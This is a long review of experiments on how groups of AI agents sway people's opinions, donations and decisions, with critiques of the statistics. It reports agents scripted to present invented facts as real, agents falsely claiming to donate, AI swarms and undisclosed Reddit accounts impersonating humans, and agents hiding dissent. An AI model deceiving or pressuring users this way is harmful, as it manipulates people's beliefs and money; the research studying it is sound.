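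Suppose Noor mildly favours self-driving cars, with a score of 4.6, and the agents argue against them. If she scores 4.0 afterwards, her opinion change is 4.6 − 4.0, or 0.6. A negative result would mean she had moved away from the agents' position.

The team also calculated polarisation, which is how much further a person ends up from the middle of the scale, 3.5:

Polarisation change = |*O* after − 3.5| − |*O* before − 3.5|

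If the agents had supported self-driving cars and Noor had gone from 4.6 to 5.2, her polarisation change would be 1.7 − 1.1, or 0.6. Her opinion change would also be 0.6. The two formulas always give the same number for someone who starts on the agents' side and stays there.

Opinion change and polarisation change differ if a participant crosses the midpoint of the scale, which is 3.5. Suppose Noor starts at 3.7, hears the agents agree with her, and ends at 2.3. Her opinion change is −1.4 because she moved away from the agents' position. But her polarisation change is 1.2 − 0.2, or +1.0, as if their support had strengthened her original view.

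### Three agents against one

When the agents disagreed with the participant, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.509 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one agent moved 0.161 points away. The 0.67-point gap is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large for two conversations that together took about 24 minutes.

The table gives the p-value for each comparison of the three group sizes. Where the paper gives only a threshold, the p-value comes from the test statistic the paper reports.

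| Conversations compared | Opinion change | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Violent video games | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Agents agreed with the participant | 0.54 | 0.007 |
| Agents disagreed with the participant | 0.03 | 0.39 |

On self-driving cars, the number of agents made no detectable difference to opinions. Unfamiliarity with the cars is unlikely to explain this. In each group, between 16 and 31 per cent of participants had been in a self-driving car, while at least 74 per cent had played a violent video game. If people are easier to persuade about things they haven't tried, cars should have shown the larger effect. Two topics are too few to tell which result is typical.

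Three of the eight tests were significant, more than chance would usually produce. None would remain significant under the strictest correction for running eight tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. That correction is conservative here because the tests reuse the same answers. The evidence for an advantage of three agents over one is therefore promising, but the study needs to be repeated with more people and topics.

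The polarisation result is weaker. When the agents agreed with the participant, polarisation rose significantly more with five agents (0.580 points) than with three (0.132). With one agent it rose by 0.252, which did not differ significantly from either. So polarisation did not increase steadily with the number of agents, and the data do not show that a group polarises people more than a single agent does.

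The table also shows that when the agents agreed with the participant, the group sizes differed clearly on polarisation but not on opinion change, although the two formulas should give nearly everyone the same number. Some participants may have crossed the middle of the scale, as Noor did, or the agents may have matched a stance that differed from the participant's score. The team also used different statistical tests for the two measures. Without individual scores to check these explanations, the result is poor evidence that agreeable agents entrench people's views.

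### Pressure, evidence and wanting to belong

To find out why groups had more influence, the team asked participants to rate two statements about informational influence and two about normative influence. One informational statement was that they accepted the agents' opinion because the agents had persuaded them. One normative statement was that they had felt they had to agree.

Informational influence did not differ significantly in any comparison between group sizes. Participants also found the arguments about equally convincing whoever gave them. When the agents disagreed with them, 32 per cent of people with one agent called the arguments accurate and convincing, compared with 27 per cent with three and 37 per cent with five.

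Normative influence was higher with five agents than with one, averaging 3.833 versus 3.129 out of 7 on self-driving cars and 3.717 versus 2.919 on video games. When the agents disagreed with the participant, it was also significantly higher with three agents than with one. Even the highest averages were below 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not feel obliged to agree.

One set of these averages contains a mistake. The paper reports the same averages for agents that agreed and agents that disagreed, 3.750 with five agents and 2.935 with one. Everyone discussed one topic with agreeing agents and the other with opposing agents, so the averages for the two stances must add up to the same total as the averages for the two topics. They do so only if one of the two pairs is about 3.80 with five agents and 3.11 with one, which reduces the gap in that pair from 0.82 to 0.69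 points.

The share of participants who said, when asked, that they had felt pressure to agree also rose with the number of agents, from 3 per cent with one agent (one person) to 12 per cent with three (four people) and 20 per cent with five (six people). One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". NUS Computing's article for general readers, *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), presents these percentages as evidence that people's social reflexes respond to an artificial group even when they know it is artificial. That fits the participants who felt pressure, but 80 per cent of those with five agents reported none.

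Song and colleagues conclude that the agents influenced people through normative pressure and a wish to belong, rather than by making an opinion look better supported. They suggest that users see several agents as one system repeating itself, but they did not ask participants about this. Users would be right to see the agents that way, because agreement between copies adds no evidence.

The timing of the final survey doesn't quite fit this conclusion. Participants gave their final opinions after the chat had ended, when they no longer had to disagree with anyone. A change that lasted until then suggests that some of them were persuaded, perhaps because a point sounds more reasonable when somebody else endorses it. The questionnaire could have missed this, since people often don't know what changed their minds.

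Earlier research mostly found the opposite pattern. According to *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, computers and robots reliably exert informational influence, especially on difficult tasks, but their normative influence is inconsistent and often depends on a human-like appearance. Many of those experiments used tasks with a correct answer, such as judging lines. On such tasks a machine may be more accurate than a person, which is also a reason to treat factual decisions, the subject of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), separately. Whether to allow self-driving cars is partly a question of values, on which an agent has no special authority.

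Moral judgments are a closer comparison. In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), people judged others' moral character in virtual reality while surrounded by avatars. Group pressure changed their judgments 28 per cent of the time, and it made no difference whether the researchers said that humans or AI controlled the avatars. This supports the idea that artificial groups can put pressure on people even when a question has no checkable answer.

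It is less clear that people want to belong to such groups. Two participants who faced three agents described feeling like an outsider or the odd one out, and both connected this with the host pointing out that the agents agreed, but this doesn't show that they wanted to join. If people conformed in order to belong, those who feel excluded in their lives should be especially ready to conform. *Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026) found that, among 354 people, those who reported more social exclusion conformed less to opinions from an AI, though not to opinions from humans. The study measured exclusion rather than creating it, so something else about these people may explain the result. Still, it counts against the idea that lonely people will follow agents to be accepted by them.

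### Did five agents provoke resistance?

Three agents changed participants' measured opinions significantly more than one agent did, but five agents did not. Pressure does not seem to explain this result, because participants with five agents felt more pressure than those with one. They were also the most likely to say that an opposing group had influenced them to some extent, at 37 per cent, compared with 29 per cent with three agents and 18 per cent with one.

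Song and colleagues attribute this to psychological reactance, people's tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten their freedom to decide. Five agents arguing against Noor might annoy her enough that she defends her view more firmly than before. Three might look like a consensus without making her feel attacked.

The explanation is reasonable and has some support from older work. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, cite a 2009 experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues in which adding one-sided artificial persuaders increased participants' sense of alienation and reduced the number persuaded.

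Song and colleagues did not measure reactance. They also report no significant difference between three and five opposing agents, so the apparent drop in influence with five may be chance. The data therefore don't establish the claim in NUS Computing's article that the influence of five agents dropped because people pushed back.

Students in Asch's experiments yielded to three opponents almost as often as to larger groups. If agents work similarly, three and five would have about the same effect, and a study with 30 people per group would often show one ahead of the other by chance. Also, when five agents split five arguments, each makes only one point, which may look more like reading out lines than holding an opinion.

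An experiment could test the reactance explanation by asking participants, right after the agents' arguments, how angry they felt and how much they felt the agents were trying to decide for them. If reactance is responsible, these ratings should be higher with five agents, and the people who give the highest ratings should move furthest from the agents' side. Designers could also test whether a larger group regains its influence when the agents open with a line such as "You might not agree, and that's okay", as Song and colleagues suggest. Song and colleagues also suggest letting an agent side with the user, which would add the effects of dissent.

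### Were younger people easier to influence?

Song and colleagues report that younger participants were more susceptible to several agents, and they recommend safeguards for young users. By their regression estimates, a participant ten years younger moved about 0.26 points further towards the agents' position on video games when there were three agents, and reported about 0.35 points more normative influence on self-driving cars when there were five.

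By chance, the five-agent group was younger, with an average age of 31.9, compared with 38.5 for one agent and 38.8 for three. This gap affects comparisons between the groups. If younger people feel more normative influence, a younger group will report more of it regardless of the number of agents. The gap can't have produced the regression results, because the team ran each regression within a single group.

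The paper's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that age could account for about a third of the gap in normative influence between the five-agent and one-agent groups on self-driving cars. The five-agent group was 6.6 years younger, and each year of age was associated with a 0.0347-point difference in normative influence, which gives 0.23 points of the 0.70-point gap. The true share could be much smaller, since age had no clear effect among people with one agent. The team checked whether the groups differed in expertise, conformity and attitudes to AI, but did not adjust for age.

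The age difference also makes the lack of an effect of five agents on opinion slightly more puzzling. If young people change their minds more easily, the youngest group should have changed their opinions more.

The age finding is fragile. The team tested whether age predicted seven outcomes in each of three groups. About one of those 21 tests would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance; two did, and two more came close. Age predicted opinion change only with three agents and normative influence only with five. The team did not test whether age matters more with several agents than with one, which it would have to show to claim that young people are especially susceptible to groups. The participants were also adults, so the results provide little evidence about teenagers.

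The paper's warning about less educated users has even less support, because people with less education reported more normative influence only when they talked with a single agent.

### Agents that make giving look normal

The same five researchers also tested whether a group of agents could get people to give money, as well as change their opinions. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), participants read about the charity Save the Children and chose how much of their $5 payment to donate. They then discussed donating with five agents and chose again.

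Campaigns often encourage good behaviour by telling people how common it is, for example that most hotel guests reuse their towels. These messages require a real group of people who behave that way. Feng and colleagues investigated whether agents could take the place of that group. They also varied whether the agents' apparent ethnicity, gender, age and occupation resembled the participant's own, with half the participants in each condition.

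After excluding five people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 29. The percentages they report imply groups of 13 and 16.

| | Agents similar to the participant | Agents different from the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Average donation before the chat | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Average donation after the chat | $1.04 | $0.38 |
| People who raised their donation | 8 of 13 | 4 of 16 |
| Sense that the group donates | 6.21 | 5.31 |
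| Peer pressure | 4.75 | 3.11 |
| Conformity | 4.97 | 3.27 |

The increase in donations was significant with similar agents and just missed significance with different ones (p = 0.06). Nobody in either group reduced their donation. Similar agents seem to have worked better, though the evidence is weak. The researchers report a significant difference between the groups in how many people gave more, but their test is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.07.

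People also conform more to human groups they belong to. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 repetition of Asch's experiment with 76 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who followed the majority more when its members were from their own group.

The donation experiment can't show that several agents work better than one, or even that agents are needed, because every participant talked with five agents. People might also give more after reading the same arguments about children in need, or because a second request suggests that their first answer was too low. Adding a single-agent group and a group that only read the arguments would separate these explanations.

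The experiment has one clear advantage over the opinion study. Participants believed the money would come out of their pay, so the researchers measured behaviour and not just what people said about themselves.

Some participants gave because they believed the others were giving. One explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." But agents earn no money and give up nothing when they say they donate. Unlike a true message about hotel guests reusing towels, an agent's claim to be a donor gives no information about what other people do. The charity benefits either way, but the participant has paid partly because of donations that never happened.

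### Using several agents for public benefit

Song and colleagues propose using groups of agents to help people stop smoking, eat better and learn. Their strongest practical argument is that a designer can increase influence without writing new content. A health app could present its existing advice through three characters.

Three agents could help someone who has decided to stop smoking by reminding her of her own reasons when she wants a cigarette. Pushing her towards a goal that the app's owner picked would be different. The donation study shows how easily the two can blur, since four participants said they felt pressured to give to a good cause.

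Nobody has yet shown that the influence lasts. Both experiments ended after one session, but changes to smoking or diet would have to last for months. The best long-term evidence on AI companions for healthy habits involves only one agent. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial that randomly assigned 280 people to exercise alone, with a human partner or with an AI partner. Human partners created a stronger sense of social presence, while AI partners gave steadier encouragement and more reliably built a working alliance, a sense of pursuing a shared task.

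This suggests that a good health agent doesn't need to simulate a group. A single agent can be useful through daily contact with the user. Several agents might add variety or different expertise, but a designer can provide those without having all the agents try to persuade the user at once.

### Artificial majorities

Multiple agents can also be used to make an opinion look more popular than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a goal and vary their wording so that they seem unconnected. One operator could use thousands of these accounts to spread a view in different communities. People who saw it in many places would think it was widely held, even though it all came from one source.

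Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with users of a Reddit debating forum without telling them the accounts were AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that Reddit banned the accounts and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

An AI account posing as a human can persuade people who would have discounted a bot. But participants in Song and colleagues' study knew they were talking to AI, and three agents still changed their opinions more than one did. Labeling AI accounts may therefore reduce the danger without removing it.

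Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, show how labels and the number of agents might interact. They put people and agents in groups of 24 and paired them at random for 40 rounds, without revealing which participants were agents. Each pair described the same abstract shape and saw how closely their descriptions matched. In groups with few agents, people's descriptions prevailed, with words like "rabbit" and "sit". When three quarters of the group were agents, everyone converged on the agents' descriptions, which used words like "triangle" and "square".

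People in groups dominated by agents adopted the final description but agreed with it less than people in groups with few agents did. In groups where agents made up half or less, participants were less willing to copy a partner they took for an AI. Where agents were the large majority, this pattern reversed, but only six people took part in such a group, so the reversal needs confirming. The game also rewarded matching, which gave participants a reason to adopt descriptions they disliked. Voters have less reason to adopt an unwelcome opinion just because it is common. Still, the result shows that a group can look united when its human members are not convinced.

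The evidence from actual influence campaigns is less alarming. Schroeder and colleagues note that during Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They predict that AI will remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators, but people scrolling past messages are harder to persuade than paid participants who have to read every one.

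Simple signals from bots can also fail to change behavior. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from an account that either looked human or announced it was a bot. Across 2,442 observations, the awards did not make people post more. When a bot said the award came from a lottery, recipients posted slightly less over the next 12 hours, although the researchers did not correct this result for the many comparisons they made. An award is much weaker than an argument, so the finding applies more to simple signals than to agents that can hold a conversation.

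Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning groups could counter manipulation by sending out agents of their own, because honest campaigners can't use deception and impersonation, and platforms tend to spread outrage faster than civility. They would rather make manipulation harder. Platforms would look for accounts that act together suspiciously often, whatever their opinions, and outsiders would audit the results. Song and colleagues would also limit how many bots one organisation may run.

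These defences suit public networks, where the platform and the manipulator are usually different parties. In a private group chat, the company that runs the service also writes every agent's instructions. Searching for coordinated agents would be pointless there, because the product is designed to coordinate them. A user like Noor would need to know whether the agents share a model and whether anyone has told them to agree.

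## Agents that agree, dissent or change sides during a chat

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, all the agents took the same side throughout. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, studied chats in which agents disagree with one another or change sides while the user watches. On factual questions, people's opinions moved furthest when all three agents opposed them, but some of that movement was away from the agents' position. On questions of value, the number of agents on each side made no detectable difference.

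### Compliance and conversion

The experiment draws on the social psychologist Serge Moscovici, who argued that majorities and minorities influence people differently. People who face a majority compare themselves with the group, and many go along with it to avoid rejection. This compliance is quick and public but often temporary. A minority can't threaten people with rejection in the same way, but if it sticks to its position, people may start to wonder whether it is right. That can lead to conversion, a change of private belief that takes longer to appear and lasts longer.

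In Moscovici's colour experiments, a minority consistently called blue slides green, and the other participants agreed on only about 8 per cent of trials. Researchers still counted this as influence, because the minority was outnumbered and its answer was wrong.

Deutsch and Gerard's terms, normative and informational influence, describe why people change an answer. Compliance is a change in the public answer, while conversion is a change in private belief. A later, private answer would help to distinguish compliance from conversion, but Lee and Lee took all their measurements within a single half-hour session.

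### Four rounds with three agents

The 127 participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States and were 49 years old on average. Each discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value statement, for example that restaurant customers must always leave a tip. They first rated their opinion on a slider from −50 (strongly oppose) to 50 (strongly support) and their confidence from 0 to 100. The software then prompted each of three GPT-4o agents to support or oppose the participant's opinion. Participants repeated both ratings after each of four rounds of messages.

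Lee and Lee randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. The table lists the agents that opposed the participant in each round. Any other agents supported the participant.

| Round | Majority (41 people) | Minority (43 people) | Diffusion (43 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 3 | Agent 3 |
| 2 | Agents 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 3 | Agent 3 |
| 3 | Agents 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 3 | Agents 1 and 3 |
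| 4 | Agents 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 3 | Agents 1, 2 and 3 |

Minority and Diffusion were identical until round 3, so any difference between them before then must be due to chance.

An agent opposing a true statement had instructions to present an invented fact as real. For example, it might claim that Cleopatra lived closer in time to the building of the Great Pyramid than to the Moon landing, when the reverse is true. One participant said the agents were convincing on the factual question because they quoted "exact years and definitions", some of which may have been made up.

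A participant who moved towards the agents' position could therefore have been correcting a mistake or making a new one. Lee and Lee do not report which happened more often, so their results measure influence but not over-reliance.

### Larger changes of opinion, in both directions

The next table shows the average change from the first rating to the last. "Distance moved" counts movement in either direction. "Net movement" counts movement towards the opposing side as positive and movement away from it as negative, so a negative average means that people ended up more convinced of their original view.

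| | Majority | Minority | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: distance moved | 39.5 | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Factual: net movement | 16.2 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Factual: rise in confidence | 22.4 | 14.2 | 28.0 |
| Value: distance moved | 15.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Value: net movement | 5.2 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Value: rise in confidence | 9.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 |

On factual questions, people in Majority moved further than people in Diffusion after every round, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. They also moved further than people in Minority after round 3 (0.67) and round 4 (0.75).

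Net movement did not differ significantly between conditions in any round. Three opposing agents seem to have moved people more than one did, but in both directions, and these movements partly cancel in the net figure. In Majority, an average distance of 39.5 points and a net movement of 16.2 imply that people moved an average of about 27.8 points towards the agents and 11.6 away from them. For Minority, the figures are 21.1 points towards the dissenting agent and 7.4 away. In each condition, between two thirds and three quarters of the movement was towards the opposing side.

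Some people who moved away had checked the agents' claims and become surer of their own view. Others reacted against what felt like coordinated pressure. On factual questions, 46 per cent of people in the Majority group switched sides at least once, compared with 26 per cent in the Minority group and 37 per cent in the Diffusion group, but these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

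The distances for value questions are almost identical. Lee and Lee suggest that personal values outweighed the agents' agreement on these questions, whereas people took agreement as a sign of accuracy on factual ones. This is plausible, but the agents also argued differently on the two kinds of question. Their instructions called for evidence on factual questions, and for appeals to social approval, shared values and reputation on value questions. Someone who enjoys not tipping may find "people will disapprove" a weak argument. Giving agents evidence on value questions too, such as figures on waiters' pay, would help to separate the two explanations.

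Song and colleagues found that three opposing agents changed users' opinions more than a single agent did, on topics that were partly about values. But their single agent was alone in the chat, while the dissenter in Minority had two other agents arguing against it.

### Did growing agreement make people more confident?

On factual questions, confidence rose in every condition, even among people whom all three agents contradicted. Some of the increase may have come from answering five times rather than from the agents. A group that rated the statements repeatedly without agents would have shown how much repetition contributed.

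By the end, confidence had risen more in Diffusion than in Minority (effect size 0.77), while Majority did not differ significantly from either. Counting both rises and falls as change, confidence changed more in Majority than in Minority after rounds 2 and 3 (effect sizes 0.80 and 0.67).

In a workshop paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, even when the agents offer nothing new. One participant's comment fits this: "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something."

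The timing weakens this explanation. After round 2, before any agent had changed sides, confidence had already risen by 17.9 points in Diffusion and 7.3 in Minority. This 10.6-point gap is about three quarters of the final gap of 13.8. Between rounds 2 and 4, confidence rose by another 10.1 points in Diffusion and 6.9 in Minority, so the agents' change of sides can account for only about 3 points of the gap. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, chance alone could easily produce a 5-point difference here. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that growing agreement caused the late rise in Diffusion.

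The Diffusion condition looks more persuasive when opinion change is measured from round 2 than it does in the final averages. Over the last two rounds, opinions moved a net 8.7 points towards the opposing side in Diffusion and 0.8 points in Minority. People may well have followed the agents that switched sides. This difference could also be due to chance, at roughly 1.3 standard errors, but it would be worth testing with several times as many people.

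### Little sign of conversion

If Moscovici's theory applied directly to AI agents, participants should have reported more compliance in the Majority condition and more conversion in the Minority condition, but they reported neither. On factual questions, agreement with statements about answering against one's true belief (compliance) averaged 2.3 to 2.5 out of 7 across the three conditions. Agreement with statements about a real change of belief (conversion) averaged 4.7 to 4.9.

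Lee and Lee see possible early signs of conversion in how opinions moved. On factual questions, 14 of 43 people in the Minority group stayed on the agents' side of their starting point after every round, compared with 10 of 41 in the Majority group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Some participants said the dissenting agent made them recheck their facts, the kind of thinking Moscovici described, but nobody knows whether their new opinions lasted until the next day.

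On factual questions, participants trusted the agents in Majority least, even though those agents moved opinions furthest. The average trust rating was 3.53 out of 7 for the agents in Majority and 4.79 for those in Minority.

Lee and Lee conclude that people found the dissenting agent more trustworthy than the unanimous ones. However, the Minority score averages ratings of the dissenter with ratings of the two agents that supported the participant, and people tend to think well of those who agree with them. When the researchers compared the agents separately, the dissenter scored slightly lower than the two supportive agents, but not significantly. People may still have trusted the dissenter more than the agents in Majority, but the main comparison can't establish that.

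### How people judged the agents' independence

In Lee and Lee's workshop paper, participants paid attention to how the agents behaved as a group as well as to what they argued. They considered whether the agents listened and responded, whether their reasoning was coherent and easy to check, whether they seemed independent, and what it meant when they agreed or changed sides. Participants viewed repetition negatively. One participant thought the unanimous agents looked "coordinated or scripted" and wondered why none of them raised a counterpoint.

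In Minority, some participants dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and treated the dissenter as more independent. This is a sensible way to judge people, because a colleague who contradicts you in a meeting risks annoying you and so probably has a reason. The AI agents faced no such risk. All three ran on GPT-4o, with instructions that fixed their positions. The participants were right to discount the supportive agents, but the dissenter's disagreement was no better evidence of independent thought.

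As agents switched sides to join the dissenter, some people became more confident, while others suspected that the agents were just going along with one another or that someone had arranged the change. It had been arranged, because the software replaced Agent 1's instructions before round 3 and Agent 2's before round 4. Under the new instructions, the agent had to acknowledge its change of mind naturally, refer to something Agent 3 had said earlier and concede a minor point, all in one sentence. The agents therefore explained their switches, but they would have explained any switch, however bad the argument for it.

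Lee and Lee do not report how many people made each kind of judgment, so the comments are better evidence of what kinds people make than of how common each one is. One quotation also fits poorly with the Majority condition it is meant to illustrate. The participant felt safe because the agents agreed with "what I already thought", but all three agents in that condition opposed the participant's original view.

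### Agents can converge without new evidence

Lee and Lee's agents followed a script, but language models also move towards one another's answers without being scripted to. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer multiple-choice exam questions separately. On questions where the agents disagreed, 37 per cent of answers changed when an agent had to reconsider without any information about the others. Of the answers that had not changed, 29 per cent changed to another agent's answer when the agent saw which options the others had chosen, but not their reasons.

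Of those 960 switches to another agent's answer, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In all three cases, a user watching the chat would see one agent adopt another's answer.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions. They told each agent only what the other agents in its group had chosen. For almost all the models and topics, one formula described how likely an agent was to pick the first position:

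*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (*m* + *h*)))

Here *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (all for the second position) to 1 (all for the first), *h* is the model's own leaning, and β is how strongly the model tends to follow the majority. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

If β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, a slight leaning towards the first position, an agent in an evenly divided group picks that position 60 per cent of the time. When four fifths of the group already support the second position, *m* is −0.6 and the chance falls to 12 per cent. As the agents keep updating their choices, the group settles with more than 95 per cent of them supporting the second position, even though each leans slightly towards the first. With one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck like this on over 60 per cent of the topics. These simulations used groups of 50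 agents, far more than a normal group chat, where a single agent changing its answer has a much larger effect.

Models also respond to the social setting. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether a banana or an apple would look better in a room, after giving each model a preference and telling it that others preferred the opposite. Four of the six followed the others more often when told that everyone would see their vote than when told that the ballot was secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review. Because the question has no correct answer, this looks like normative influence. But a model that has learned from human writing may just be imitating how a person would vote in that meeting, so the result doesn't show that the model wants approval.

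An agent that gives in to a consensus may still retain information that contradicts it and points to the agent's original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted agents insisted on a wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8 and 90 per cent of agents gave in, depending on the model. Ni and Zou then searched the model's internal calculations for the unstated step, in this case "Spain". In three of the four models, agents that had given in still showed clear traces of it, though Ni and Zou do not call this a belief.

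In one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, hiding the agent's own first answer increased the share that gave in from 8 to 89 per cent. A chat program that drops old messages to save space could therefore unintentionally make some agents more likely to give in.

In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a few agents kept repeating a false claim, and the other agents' private answers changed more than their public statements did. Moscovici described a similar pattern in people influenced by a minority. Agents' messages to the group can therefore understate how much they agree, as well as overstate it.

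### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Lee and Lee propose several ways to help users judge a group of agents, but their experiment tested only the effect of including a dissenter. Other researchers have tested related measures, mostly on groups of models with no user present.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Show which sources, tools and memory the agents share | Only suggested |
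| Record why an agent changed its position | Only suggested |
| Pause the user when agreement or confidence rises quickly | Only suggested |
| Require outside evidence before an agent changes its position | Only suggested; Hao and colleagues tested a cruder block on models |
| Tell agents not to withhold dissent | Tested on models, with some benefit |
| Include a dissenting agent | Tested on people, with mixed results |

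**Showing users that agents share sources** addresses the mistake behind the "yes-men" judgment. If a label showed that all three agents used the same model and the same two web pages, a user would have less reason to treat their agreement as three opinions or the dissenter as an outsider. People may not make full use of such a label, though, as Łajewska and Balog found with notes about the weaknesses of answers. A simple test would be to show everyone the same chat and tell only half of them that the agents share a model.

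Asking agents to explain their own changes of position is less promising, because a model can easily give a reason for a switch that someone else ordered, as the agents in Diffusion did. The program could instead list any new information the agent had received since its last answer. If the list contained only other agents' messages, the user would know that the agent had no new source for the switch.

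**Pausing the user** gives people time to think, but rapid agreement also occurs when the agents are right, so a pause would sometimes interrupt a useful correction. Asking people to commit to an answer first may not protect them much. It helped Deutsch and Gerard's students, but they could see the lines for themselves. Lee and Lee's participants also recorded an opinion first, and those in the Majority condition still moved by an average of 39.5 points on factual questions. A pause would probably help more if it included a link to something the user could check.

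Restricting how agents influence one another can block good changes along with bad ones. Hao and colleagues tried to stop agents from adopting one another's answers, but their method used no information about which answers were correct. It prevented both corrections and new errors, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Lee and Lee's version is more selective because it would let an agent change its position if it had outside evidence, but it would depend on the quality of that evidence.

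**Encouraging agents to voice dissent** has better support. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied nine models and worked out when a group that starts with a wrong majority can recover. In their mathematical model, it can do so only if agents that disagree with the majority hide this less often than a critical rate:

*c*\* = γ ÷ (γ + *a*)

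Here *a* is how often an agent that goes along with the majority also privately adopts the majority's answer, and γ is how much more often visible disagreement leads to corrections than to new errors. If *a* is 0.6 and γ is 0.2, the critical rate is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 per cent, and a correct minority that hides its disagreement more often than that will die out.

Agents instructed to answer honestly hid their dissent less often, and their discussions improved accuracy more. But models that reason at length before answering stayed above the critical rate whatever their instructions, because they readily adopted the majority's answer in private too. When the researchers forced agents built on four models to state their private answers, only GPT-4o mini benefited, because the other three were already doing so.

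In *More Isn't Always Better*, a single AI that visibly dissented partly relieved the pressure on people to follow the majority, but their decisions did not necessarily become more accurate. An agent's consistency may also affect its influence. In Chen and colleagues' shape-naming game, agents influenced people much less when the agents' own descriptions kept changing. Designers who add an agent that always disagrees should therefore tell users that this is its role, or users may take its persistence as a sign that it knows something the other agents don't.

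## Decisions made with advice from a panel of AIs

Lee and Lee measured how far three agents moved people's opinions, but did not report whether people ended up closer to the truth. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba of the University of Tokyo used questions with known answers, so they could count how often people accepted good advice and bad advice. People made slightly better decisions with three AI advisers than with one on two of three tasks, and five advisers brought no clear further gain. People followed unanimous panels most readily, and in one task they usually followed them even when their own first answer had been right.

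### Fifty predictions, each with a second chance

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through Lancers, a Japanese site for paid online work, and gave each of them 50 predictions of one kind:

- *Income*: does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? The profiles came from US census data of about 1994 and listed seven facts, such as occupation and weekly working hours.
- *Reoffending*: will this defendant in Florida reoffend within two years?
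- *Dating*: will this person want to see their speed-dating partner again?

Participants first answered alone and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They then read each adviser's prediction, with a short explanation, and answered again. On average, 64 per cent of their first answers were right.

The advisers were decision trees rather than chatbots. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases with a series of tests, such as whether someone is married and then whether they work more than 40 hours a week. The researchers trained many trees on 500 other profiles. For each task, they kept between 30 and 36 trees that each got exactly 35 of the 50 test profiles right, or 70 per cent. The trees made the predictions, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations that participants read, basing each one on the three facts that had counted most in the tree's prediction.

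The first study gave 260 people one, three or five advisers. The second gave another 88 people three advisers with human faces and names.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Someone who agreed with the advisers from the start gives no sign of having relied on them, so the most useful measures look only at disagreements. Tsuchiya and Baba took theirs from He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*:

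Switch fraction = times the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements

Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to a correct AI answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI was right

Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ disagreements in which the person was right

With several advisers, "the AI's answer" means the majority's answer. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the ideal is a score of 1 on both.

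Suppose Marta's first answer differs from her panel's on ten income profiles. The panel is right about six of them and Marta about four.

| | Panel right (6) | Marta right (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Marta switches | 5 | 3 |
| Marta keeps her answer | 1 | 1 |

Her switch fraction is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. Her RAIR is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, and her RSR is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. She ends up with six right answers, five from switching and one from keeping her first answer.

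Marta's RSR alone suggests that she relies on the panel far too much. But she got six right, the same number as if she had switched every time, and she would have got only four right if she had never switched. To do better, she would have to tell the panel's good advice from its bad advice, which is how *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance.

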